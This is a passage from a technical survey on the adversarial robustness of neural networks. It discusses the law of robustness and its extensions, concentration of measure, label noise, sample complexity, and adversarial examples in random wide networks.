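For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke took n = 14 million and images of about 200,000 numbers each. Assuming an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude smaller, they predicted that good robust models would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The 100 billion in Bubeck's public summary is the top of this range. The networks robustly trained on ImageNet by then had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, so they suggested that robust ImageNet models might be missing simply because networks were too small.

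The forecast depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. With the estimate of about 40 that Bubeck and Sellke cite, nd is only 560 million, which robustly trained networks had already reached in size. With the full pixel count, it is 2.8 trillion. They warn that published estimates of intrinsic dimension may not suit this purpose. For example, a sphere of radius r satisfies isoperimetry as if its dimension were d/r², so data that occupy a small region have a larger effective dimension.

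Nobody knows the noise level σ² for these data sets, so Bubeck and Sellke tentatively equate it with the error of reasonably good models on clean test images, which is a couple of percent for MNIST. They think versions of the law may hold without noise, but proving this would require considering how learning algorithms behave, not just which functions a network can represent.

The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant in l2, whereas Madry and colleagues measured robust accuracy on test images in l-infinity. They also trained their networks to resist attacks, so the comparison is relevant to how large a robust network must be, but it is not evidence that ordinary training would make a network of that size robust.

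### Stopping early and compressing a large network

The law applies only to models that fit the training data below the noise level. It therefore doesn't apply if training stops as soon as the training error reaches that level, and a small network might then be robust. Bubeck and Sellke regard experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter as confirmation, because continued adversarial training lowered the robust training error while performance under attack on test images got worse.

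Early stopping can keep a network from fitting noise, but that alone doesn't make the network robust. A function that has fitted no noise can still be steep, as the linear classifier with 3,072 small weights was. The experiments also used adversarial training, so they don't show what early stopping achieves alone. The exception still weakens the claim that robustness requires many parameters, because it leaves open whether a small network that tolerates some training errors can be robust.

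Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation barely helps to get round the law. In distillation, a trainer fits a large network and then trains a small one to copy it, hoping that the copy will inherit the original's smoothness. Their theorem also covers networks with p potential weights of which only s are nonzero, and for these the bound is about √(nd / (s log p)). If the original has ten billion parameters, log p is 23, which lowers the bound for the small network by less than a factor of 5. The original would have to be exponentially large to lower the bound much further.

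Pruning deletes most of a trained network's weights, and the choice of which weights to keep can itself store information about the labels. Kumar, Luo and Sellke extended the law to this case in 2024. According to Peter, their effective parameter count includes the information this choice shares with the data.

### Unlimited weights and heavier tails

Some limit on the weights is necessary in general, because a single real number has infinitely many digits, so one parameter can index a list of functions that includes a smooth fit to each possible set of labels. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network that has a K of order d^(3/2) and fits at least three quarters of the random labels on up to 2^d/100 points by varying only one parameter. Its activation function is so contrived that they cannot write it down explicitly.

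This trick does not work for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the law for these networks up to one logarithmic factor, with no limit on the weights. This settles, for these units, a conjecture that Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj made before the general theorem. If the hidden layer has m units, K must be at least of order √(n/m). Each unit has about d weights, so this matches √(nd/p).

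Shmalo's proof uses changes in a ReLU network's slope to bound its coefficients. Each unit switches on along a flat boundary in the input space, where the network's slope jumps by the unit's coefficient. Once units with the same boundary have been merged, a typical point on one boundary lies on no other, so no other unit can cancel the jump. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant K can change by at most 2K, from −K to K, so every coefficient is at most 2K, however large the original weights were. A finite grid can therefore cover these coefficients. The argument depends on the sharp corners that ReLU units create, and does not extend directly to smooth activation functions.

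For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke's argument gives a bound of √(nd/(Dp)), which leaves open the possibility that a deep network can be smoother than a wide one with the same number of parameters. They know of no example where depth has this effect, and the factor D almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms is at most polynomial in size.

Peter relaxes the assumption that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which requires the probability of a large deviation to shrink as fast as it does for a Gaussian. Data whose coordinates follow Laplace distributions do not satisfy it for any c, because their tails are heavier. Peter proves that the √(nd/p) law still holds for such data as long as p times a logarithmic factor is at most 61n. Since this factor is at least 3.9, the result covers at most about 16 parameters per example, whereas the original law requires d parameters per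 example for K to be of order 1.

For larger networks, Peter's lower bound is weaker, of order n√d/p. For CIFAR-10's dimensions, it would allow K to fall to 1 at about 2.8 million parameters instead of 154 million. Peter also constructs data for which the weaker bound is correct, but the construction requires more than 2²⁸ parameters per example, up to logarithmic factors. For networks of practical size, it is unclear how much heavy tails reduce the number of parameters that smoothness requires.

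### Data from any distribution

Wu and colleagues dropped isoperimetry altogether and assumed only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Their bound is

K ≥ C × η × √(n/p),

and it holds in any norm. The factor d has gone, because it came from the way smooth functions concentrate around their averages in high dimensions, and arbitrary data need not behave like that. For CIFAR-10 the square root falls to 1 at 50,000 parameters instead of 154 million. Wu and colleagues infer that about one parameter per example may be enough for robustness on general data, and they point to robust fits of CIFAR-10 with a million parameters.

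The bound does not support that inference. A weaker lower bound means only that this proof rules out fewer models, and the requirement of nd parameters still holds for isoperimetric data. Wu and colleagues also proved that fitting η below the noise level requires at least about nη² parameters, whether or not the fit is smooth. Any model with that many parameters has η√(n/p) of at most about 1, so the bound never forces K much above 1 and rules out almost nothing.

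They present the result as a tight bound and a further step towards the conjecture on two-layer networks. But they state the conjecture in terms of the number of parameters, p, while Shmalo states it in terms of the number of hidden units. Since each unit has about d weights, their bound is weaker than the one in Shmalo's version by a factor of √d.

Wu and colleagues' other bound does not contain p at all. For any class of functions, however large,

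K ≥ C × η × n^(1/d).

A function that fits noisy labels must be steep where data points are crowded together. If n points fill a ball in d dimensions, neighbours are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. Noise gives some neighbours opposite labels, +1 and −1, so a function that fits both must change by 2 over that distance. For example, a thousand points on a line of length 1 are about 0.001 apart, so the slope reaches about 2,000. Extra parameters cannot reduce this slope, because the data determine it.

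In high dimensions, the growth with n is negligible unless the data set is extremely large. The value of n^(1/d) is 1.004 for CIFAR-10, 1.5 for ImageNet with an effective dimension of 40, and 3 for MNIST with an effective dimension of 10. The theorem's constants divide these values by at least 768. Wu and colleagues call this growth a "curse of big data" and suggest that practitioners might shrink the data set or pad the inputs with extra dimensions. But doubling CIFAR-10 would raise n^(1/d) by only about 0.02%, which is too little to justify discarding data.

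However, they also prove that for some distributions, any algorithm that returns a function with a bounded K needs a number of examples exponential in d to predict well on new data. With too few examples, such an algorithm can't predict well on these distributions, but with far more than that number, a smooth fit would be impossible.

### A law for classifiers

The original theorem uses squared error, but classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which penalises low confidence in the correct class. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to a family of losses that includes multi-class cross-entropy.

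Another problem is that K describes a classifier's score, not its decisions, so it is informative only relative to the size of the score. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore measure class stability, S, the average l2 distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. S also depends on typical inputs, whereas K may be large only because the score is steep in places where there are no images. Bubeck and Sellke note that an interpolating function can have an exponentially small average squared slope.

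Von Berg and colleagues assume isoperimetry and a finite class of at least e^n classifiers, with p now standing for the logarithm of its size. They also assume that even the best classifier in the class makes some errors on new data. Any classifier whose training error rate is at least η below that best rate then has

S < C × max( (1/η) × √(p/(nd)), 1/√d ),

where C again hides constants and a logarithm of 1/η. At p = n the ceiling is of order 1/√d, or 0.018 for inputs of length 1 with CIFAR-10's dimension. At p = nd it is of order 1.

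A useful classifier cannot come near that higher ceiling when the data come from a single isoperimetric distribution. The signed distance to the boundary is a smooth function, so it is nearly constant, and a classifier with S of order 1 must give almost all new inputs the same answer. For instance, if the boundary splits the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions into equal halves, the average point is only 0.014 from it. High stability on a task with two common classes requires data in separate clusters, and von Berg and colleagues note that their results extend to such mixtures.

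Extending the result to infinite classes is harder because two classifiers with nearly equal weights can disagree everywhere. For example, changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 in the score w × tanh(x) reverses every decision, although each version has only one boundary point. Von Berg and colleagues therefore measure the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio never exceeds S and follows a similar law.

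They also tested how S changes with width under ordinary training. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, from 128 to 2,048 units wide, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Training continued until each network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. To estimate S, they ran several l2 attacks on each test image and recorded the smallest change that altered the network's classification.

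On CIFAR-10, S and test accuracy both rose with width and then levelled off. The usual measures based on the size of the weights tracked accuracy less well. S also grew with width in MNIST networks whose units jump between two values and so have no finite Lipschitz constant.

Von Berg and colleagues attribute the plateau to the ideal classifier's finite average distance to its own boundary. A network that pushed its boundary farther away than this would lose accuracy. But their fully connected networks classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which is far from ideal, so the explanation has to refer to the best classifier such networks can achieve.

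The widest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 has about 36 million weights, less than a quarter of nd. Between widths of 256 and 2,048, the law's ceiling rises about fivefold. The ceiling was still rising where S levelled off, so something other than the number of parameters limited S.

On MNIST, S at first fell with width in the eight-layer networks. Von Berg and colleagues traced this to training time. Narrow networks took up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest took two. Training on cross-entropy keeps pushing the boundary away after the answers are correct, so the narrow networks had gained extra distance. When every network trained for seven passes, S rose with width throughout. This is one of the few comparisons that come close to isolating size. It supports the hopeful argument, but only for average distance on an easy data set.

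Weak attacks could have exaggerated the trend, because they overestimate the distance to the boundary. The attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images, but less often on the widest networks. Von Berg and colleagues assigned each failure the largest distance they tried, 2.0, and treat the results as conservative, since the true distance might be larger. But if the attacks merely worked less well on wide networks, S would seem to grow even if the boundary had not moved. The average can also be high even when many images lie very close to the boundary.

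Von Berg and colleagues also trained networks on artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions and increased the variance, which weakens the concentration that isoperimetry describes. At low variance, S rose with width and levelled off as before. At high variance, S fell for the widest networks. The law doesn't predict this fall, because a larger c only raises the ceiling. The result suggests that the benefit of width depends on the data, although they say that confirming this would require testing more widths and more complex data sets. They leave open whether large size is ever sufficient, and whether gradient descent favours stable classifiers.

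### Robustness on new data

Like the memorisation results, the law concerns only the training data. Bubeck and Sellke call its relationship to robust accuracy on new images a "fantastic open problem", which their own proof partly answers. For a class of functions with Lipschitz constant at most K, the gap between training and test error on clean data is at most of order K√(p/(nd)), or 1/√n if that is larger. This bound is strong when p is far below nd, but useless at K = 1 once p reaches nd, the size at which the law first permits a smooth fit to the noise.

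*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to inputs changed by an attacker. Moving an input by at most ε changes the output of a function with Lipschitz constant K by at most Kε. If the mean squared error on the clean training data is R, the error on the same data under attack is therefore at most (√R + Kε)². On new data, the error is at least σ², with or without an attack. Suppose σ² = 0.25, R = 0.16, K = 1 and ε = 0.05. Then the training error under attack is at most 0.45², or about 0.20, while the test error under attack is at least 0.25.

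A smooth network that has fitted noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is on new data. This gap comes from fitting the noise, not from the attack. Without an attack (ε = 0), the guaranteed gap would be larger, 0.09 instead of about 0.05.

From this gap, More and colleagues derive lower bounds on K for arbitrary data. When they consider all smooth functions together, they get n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues did. When they consider only functions whose average squared loss under attack, over the whole population, is below a small limit r, the bound also depends on ε and √(r/n). Leaving out constants, this second bound is informative only if η is larger than n^(−1/d) + √(r/n). For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, and η cannot exceed 1. Reducing n^(−1/d) to 0.1 would take 10 billion examples even if the effective dimension were only 10.

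More and colleagues report no experiments, and the number of parameters does not appear in their bounds. They note that the number would appear only under a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry.

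## Limits set by the data, whatever the size of the network

The lower bound in the law of robustness falls as a network gains parameters. Other limits come from how the inputs are distributed, from mislabelled training examples and from a shortage of examples. Where their assumptions hold, these limits apply however many parameters the network has.

### Rare errors close to every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built an artificial problem with two classes. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and the other over a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. A classifier that labels a point "inner" whenever ‖x‖ is below 1.15 classifies every point correctly, and no change shorter than 0.15 fools it.

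Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The proposed explanation is concentration of measure. On a high-dimensional sphere, a set that covers even a small share of the surface comes close to almost every point. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere. By an isoperimetric inequality, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single round cap at one pole, where the first coordinate exceeds some threshold. In 500 dimensions, the first coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of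 1/√500, or about 0.045. A cap containing 1% of the points therefore starts at about 2.33 × 0.045, or 0.104. Most points have a first coordinate near zero, so even with this arrangement their average distance from the cap is only about 0.104.

For an error rate μ, the same calculation gives

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d, approximately,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. To double the distance in the example, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 600,000. In 3,072 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of only 0.042.

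Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the limit for all three designs. On this problem, a larger network could become more robust only by making fewer errors, although the theorem does allow a network that makes no errors.

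Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to data that are not evenly spread. Consider any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the unit sphere. A random point of that class is either misclassified or within ε of an error, measured along the surface, with a probability of at least

1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

Here V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. If the class is spread evenly over half the sphere, V is 2, and in 3,072 dimensions at least 97% of its points are misclassified or within 0.05 of a misclassified point. But if the class is spread evenly over only a seventy-fifth of the sphere, V is 75 and the theorem guarantees nothing at this radius. The theorem also has a version for pixel values between 0 and 1, but that version is weak for l-infinity changes.

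Some random networks have decision boundaries at about the distance that these theorems allow. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in infinitely wide networks with random weights, the distance from an input to the nearest boundary is usually at least about 1/√d of the input's length, up to logarithmic factors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies a related inequality to random convolutional networks.

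### How photographs differ from points on a sphere

A large number of pixels does not by itself make a problem vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging every MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. This multiplies all l2 distances by b, and they proved the limits on robustness grow by the same factor. The enlarged images have far more dimensions, but they occupy a correspondingly tiny part of the larger space.

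Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that robustness requires data of this kind. If a classifier is robust within an l2 radius ε, nearly all the points of at least one class must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to it. In high dimensions, almost none of a region's volume is that deep. In a ball of radius 1 with 3,072 dimensions, for example, the points at least 0.1 from the surface fill about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the volume. People classify photographs robustly, so Pal and colleagues suggest that photographs probably do occupy a tiny volume. (They call such data "concentrated", which has almost the opposite meaning to concentration of measure.)

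Even if each class is concentrated in a tiny volume, a robust classifier may not exist, because two classes could share the same volume. Pal and colleagues proved that one does exist if almost all of each class is also more than 2ε away from the regions where the other classes lie. Their proof does not give a general way to find it.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this separation directly. The table gives the smallest l-infinity distance between any test image and a training image of another class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

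| Data set | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

All four distances are more than twice the attack radius. Apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the same is true within the training sets. A function based on distances to the classes, like the one Li and colleagues used, can therefore classify all these images robustly.

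However, an l-infinity distance of 0.220 means only that at least one of the 3,072 colour values differs by 56 brightness steps, which doesn't necessarily make the classes easy to tell apart. The measurements also cover only samples, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much error under attack a classifier must have on real data because of concentration of measure. They searched for a set of images that contains a given share of the data and takes in as little more as possible when extended by ε in every direction. A classifier that was wrong on exactly that set would have an error under attack equal to the share of the data in the extended set, so concentration cannot force the error any higher.

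"Empirically Measuring Concentration" found a set containing 14% of CIFAR-10 test images that grew to 29% when expanded by an l-infinity radius of 8/255, so concentration allowed an error under attack as low as 29%. An adversarially trained network with a similar error on clean images, 12.7%, had an error of 53% under attack. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, concentration allowed an error of 8.3% and the trained network had 10.7%. MNIST networks may therefore already have been near a limit of this kind, but most of the extra error that attacks caused on CIFAR-10 had another source.

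Mahloujifar and colleagues did not use the images' labels, so it is possible that no trainable classifier makes errors on the sets they found. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the labels are essential for estimating the true limit. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that a later method of measuring concentration gave an even higher estimate of the achievable robustness, which widened the gap on both data sets.

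Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth function generates images from a list of independent Gaussian numbers. If that function has Lipschitz constant L, and no class makes up more than half the data, a change of length 2L is enough to alter any classifier's output on more than 80% of images. This change gets smaller relative to a typical image as the list gets longer.

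For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues used an image generator that takes 100 random numbers as input. Their bound implies that, for a quarter of the images, a change of at most 10% of the image's length fools any classifier. The corresponding change was 0.02% for an ordinary wide residual network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The bound therefore allows for networks hundreds of times more robust than the ordinary one. They believe the true limit is lower than their bound because they made conservative assumptions about smoothness.

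Present evidence suggests that concentration of measure does not explain all of the fragility that networks show on photographs. But the structure that protects photographs from this effect creates another problem. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, an attacker can leave that surface in a great many directions. A classifier can be correct everywhere on the surface and wrong just beside it, where there are no training examples.

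### Mislabelled training examples

A network that fits every training label gives the wrong answer on each mislabelled image. That image is then an adversarial example for any correctly classified image within ε of it. As the data set grows, mislabelled images will eventually lie close to a large share of all images.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, calculated how much data this takes. Suppose that N balls of radius ε/2 cover all possible inputs, so that any two points in the same ball are at most ε apart. Let η now be the share of binary labels that flip at random. If the number of examples satisfies

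n ≥ (8N/η) × log(2N/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an error under attack of at least 25%. The network's size and training method make no difference.

The proof first sets aside the balls that contain very little of the data. In any of the remaining balls, the probability that no example of the more common class has a flipped label is at most about (1 − η/(2N))ⁿ. With enough examples, this probability is so small that all these balls almost certainly contain a mislabelled point. An attacker can then move any input of the common class to the mislabelled point in its ball.

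With 50,000 examples, 3.3% of labels wrong and δ = 1%, the guarantee holds only if 24 or fewer balls can cover all the images. At normal attack radii, real images need far more. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that if MNIST digits could lie anywhere in the 784-dimensional cube, the theorem would require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples at ε = 0.2. Yet in 2021 experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, label noise sharply increased the error under attack with only 50,000 training digits. Low intrinsic dimension does not resolve the discrepancy, because the images would have to vary in fewer than two independent directions to match the results on CIFAR-10.

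No better theorem is possible without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a problem on the sphere in which a classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels and still be robust on nearly all new points at any radius below 1/4. In 3,072 dimensions, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion. The examples are so far apart that the classifier can limit each wrong answer to its own small region, like a single bump in Bubeck and Sellke's construction.

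Trained networks apparently spread wrong answers more widely than this. Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others. They prove that this bias can greatly increase the harm. They also found that human labelling mistakes did less damage than random label flips at the same rate, so experiments with random noise probably overstate the problem in ordinary data sets.

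A network can become vulnerable in this way only if it is large enough to fit its mislabelled examples. Even a network that large does not have to fit them. Early stopping can prevent it, and Paleka and Sanyal cite experiments in which adversarially trained networks did not memorise label noise.

### Overfitting that only an attack reveals

Large models often fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well on new data, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that such a fit can still be highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They studied linear regression with more weights than examples, using the exact fit whose weights have the smallest l2 norm.

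A simplified case shows the mechanism. Suppose a few strong directions in the input determine the correct answer, and there are also N weak directions with a combined variance of T, where N is much larger than the number of examples, n. Each example's weak part then has a squared length of about T and is nearly perpendicular to those of the other examples. To fit an error of e in one label, the model adds e/T times that example's weak part to its weights, which hardly changes its predictions for the other examples.

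If the label noise has variance σ², the added weights have a total squared length of nσ²/T. A new input is nearly perpendicular to them, so they add only about nσ²/N to the mean squared error. But an attacker can move the input along these weights, which adds at least ε²nσ²/T for an l2 radius of ε.

With 10,000 examples, 10 million weak directions of total variance T = 1, and noise variance σ² = 0.1, fitting the noise adds 0.0001 to the error on clean inputs. At ε = 0.1, it adds 10 to the error under attack, which is 100 times the noise variance. Spreading the same total variance over 100 million directions reduces the added error on clean inputs to 0.00001 but leaves the added error under attack at 10. More data with the same noise increases the added error under attack.

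Hao and Zhang proved the general version. As n grows, the error on clean inputs approaches the best possible, while the error under attack grows without limit, even though the true function is robust. The noise causes this. Without it, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights and cannot be longer, so the fit stays robust. They also studied ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and proved that under a further condition no single penalty makes both errors small.

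Hao and Zhang say that they have disproved a natural conjecture drawn from the work of Bubeck and Sellke, that overparameterisation with benign overfitting would improve robustness. The result does not contradict the law of robustness itself. A linear model has one parameter per input, so p = d and the law's bound for an exact fit is of order σ√n. In the simplified case with T = 1, the added weights also have length σ√n. This link between p and d also limits the comparison with neural networks, because adding a parameter to a linear model means adding an input, whereas widening a network leaves the images unchanged. (Hao and Zhang do extend the result to two-layer networks in the kernel regime.)

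In 2022, Hamed Hassani and Adel Javanmard varied the number of parameters separately from the number of inputs. They analysed random-features regression, in which a two-layer network keeps random weights in its first layer and trains only the second. For adversarially trained models of this kind, they derived an exact formula for the error on new data under attack, in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and parameters grow in proportion. They found that a large excess of parameters can increase this error. This is stronger evidence against the hopeful argument than a failure of ordinary training would be, although it concerns networks whose first layer is not trained.

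Fitting noise does not always ruin robustness. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy labels and still be nearly optimal both with and without an attack. The proof assumes that the data come from a mixture of clusters and that the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang add that the result applies when the noise level is low.

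### When there are too few examples

Even a perfectly labelled data set can contain enough information to classify accurately but not robustly. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a simple problem in which each example has 10,000 input values. In class A, each value has a mean of +1 or −1, set by a fixed pattern, and in class B every sign is reversed. Each value also carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5.

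A linear classifier that uses a single class A example as its weights misclassifies only about 1 in 20,000 new points. But the noise in that example makes the sum of the absolute weights about four times that of the true pattern, and this sum determines how much damage an l-infinity attack can do. If the attacker can move each input by 0.5, the classifier is wrong on almost every point. Averaging ten examples, with the signs of the class B examples reversed, cancels enough of the noise to reduce the error under this attack to about 0.4%, while the true pattern would make practically no errors.

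The gap between the number of examples needed for accuracy and the number needed for robustness grows with the input dimension d. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to d^(1/4), a rate at which one example is still enough for accuracy. They proved that any learning algorithm then needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust at a fixed perturbation radius. Widening the network cannot reduce this number, because a smaller dataset doesn't contain enough information about the pattern.

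*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of examples, there is a family of problems on which every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists and a linear classifier with 100% test accuracy is easy to learn.

Li and colleagues' grid, where a coin toss decides the class at each position, has these properties when the positions far outnumber the training examples. If the grid has two positions along each of 22 axes, not counting the last axis, a robust classifier needs the results of about 4.2 million tosses, and 50,000 examples reveal at most 1.2% of them. Guessing the rest gives an average robust accuracy of no more than 50.6%. A network with millions of parameters could store every result, but it could not learn the ones missing from its data.

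These theorems establish what can happen, but not how much data photographs require. In the less contrived case of the two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units that square their inputs. This network makes no errors on either sphere exactly when 500 numbers computed from its weights all lie between 0.59 and 1. When trained on a continuous supply of new points, it met this condition and had no adversarial examples. When a network of the same width was trained on only a million points, well over half of the numbers fell outside the range, although it still made no errors on 20 million random test points.

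The amount of data a problem requires can also depend on the method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres that needs only a modest number of examples. In high dimensions, two points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from any point on the inner one. Linking every pair of points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated.

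Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found a similar contrast for data on low-dimensional surfaces. Adversarial training guarantees at best that a network is correct within ε of each training example. They proved that relying on this guarantee can require far more examples than using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest example.

Yang and colleagues tested training methods on real images and found that the three most robust had much higher robust accuracy on training images than on test images. One would expect too little data to produce such a gap, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed it for two of the methods without any new images.

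## Very wide networks close to their random starting point

A neural network becomes easier to analyse as it gets wider. Its output is a sum of contributions from many units, and when the weights are random, the sum's distribution approaches a Gaussian as the width grows. Mathematicians can therefore work out how robust a network is at widths that no computer could handle, including infinite width. These calculations work best when the weights are still random or have moved only slightly in training.

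### One gradient step on an untrained network

In 2021 Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied untrained networks with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = (1/√m) × [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_m ψ(w_m·x)].

Here ψ is the activation function, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and each weight vector wᵢ has d independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d. The inputs have length √d, and the sign of f(x) gives the class.

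With these choices, every wᵢ·x is Gaussian with variance 1. If ψ is ReLU, half the units are off at any input, and the average squared contribution of a unit is 1/2. The contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so f(x) is roughly Gaussian with variance 1/2, however large m is. The gradient of f at x points in the direction where f increases fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. Its squared length is also about 1/2.

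An attacker can therefore cancel a typical output of 0.7 with a step of length about 1. The input has length √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072. If f were exactly linear near x, a step of length 2, or 3.6% of the input's length, would flip the sign of f at 95% of inputs. None of these figures depends on the width m. An attacker who chooses a direction without looking at the network does far worse. De Palma and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide random networks, such an attacker can usually travel a fixed fraction of the distance to the origin without meeting a boundary.

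This calculation works because the function f is close enough to linear. A ReLU unit bends the function only where its input crosses zero. For d = 3,072, a step of length 1 turns the input vector by about one degree, which switches roughly 0.6% of the units on or off and changes the gradient by about a tenth of its length. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the gradient stays nearly constant over any distance much shorter than √d. They see this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks fail because they are too linear. They add that for ReLU networks, a single direction, the sum of all aᵢwᵢ, would work as an attack on every input.

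In their experiments, one step along the gradient changed the sign of the output for all 10,000 combinations of network and input once d and m exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed larger d and m. When d was only 50, the search allowed steps longer than the input, so the success rate alone is weak evidence. The size of the step needed is more informative, because it stayed about the same as d grew and so became ever smaller relative to the input.

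### Removing the limits on width

Daniely and Schacham proved the first theorem of this kind in 2020, using an attack with several gradient steps. The theorem covered only networks in which each layer is much smaller than the one before, counting the inputs as the first layer. They conjectured that the attack also works on networks without this restriction. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for a single hidden layer, as long as its width grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of inputs, d. For ReLU units, their theorem allows widths up to about exp(d^0.24), and they note that a modified proof would allow any exponent below 1/2 in place of 0.24.

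The upper limit comes from the proof method. Bubeck and colleagues needed the gradient to be stable throughout a ball around x, so they applied a union bound to a fine grid of points in it. More units create more bends in the function and require a finer grid.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to any fixed number of layers, still with a limit on width. At any point in the network, the narrowest preceding layer (the "bottleneck") determines how many dimensions the grid must cover. The step is still of order 1/√d relative to the input, but its constant factor grows exponentially with depth.

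These limits left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are robust. Montanari and Wu (2022) ruled this out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Their theorem holds for any fixed depth, nearly any activation function and any rate of growth in width. It also extends to the Gaussian process that a random network becomes at infinite width.

Montanari and Wu followed the function only along the line on which the attacker moves, instead of controlling it over the whole ball. The gradient depends on the same random weights as the function, which makes the analysis harder, so they split the first layer's weight matrix into the part that acts on x and the part that ignores x. Knowing which units are active at x reveals only the first part, so the second can be treated as freshly drawn. The output at the attacked point then reduces to a few averages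 over the units, which become more predictable as the network widens. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, the probability that a step of length r flips the sign approaches the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies between −r and r, which is 95% for r = 2 and 99.7% for r = 3.

The theorem describes a limit in which both the input dimension d and the width m go to infinity. A version with explicit error terms includes a failure probability proportional to d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4). For CIFAR-10, d^(−1/4) alone is 0.13, and Montanari and Wu do not specify the constant that multiplies it, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem at realistic sizes.

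An untrained network is useless as a classifier, so these results matter only if the weakness remains after training. De Palma and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest boundary before and after ordinary training. On MNIST the two distances were very close, and on CIFAR-10 training reduced the distance by a factor of about three.

### Training that barely moves the weights

In a very wide network, training can change the output a great deal while hardly changing any one weight. Suppose a network has m units and divides the sum of their outputs by √m. Its inputs have d coordinates and length 1, and its weight vectors have length about √d. If training moves each weight vector by at most C/√m, each unit's output changes by at most C/√m, so the network's output can change by as much as C. With d = 784, m = 100,000 and C = 10, the output can change by 10 although no weight vector, each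 of length about 28, moves more than about 0.03.

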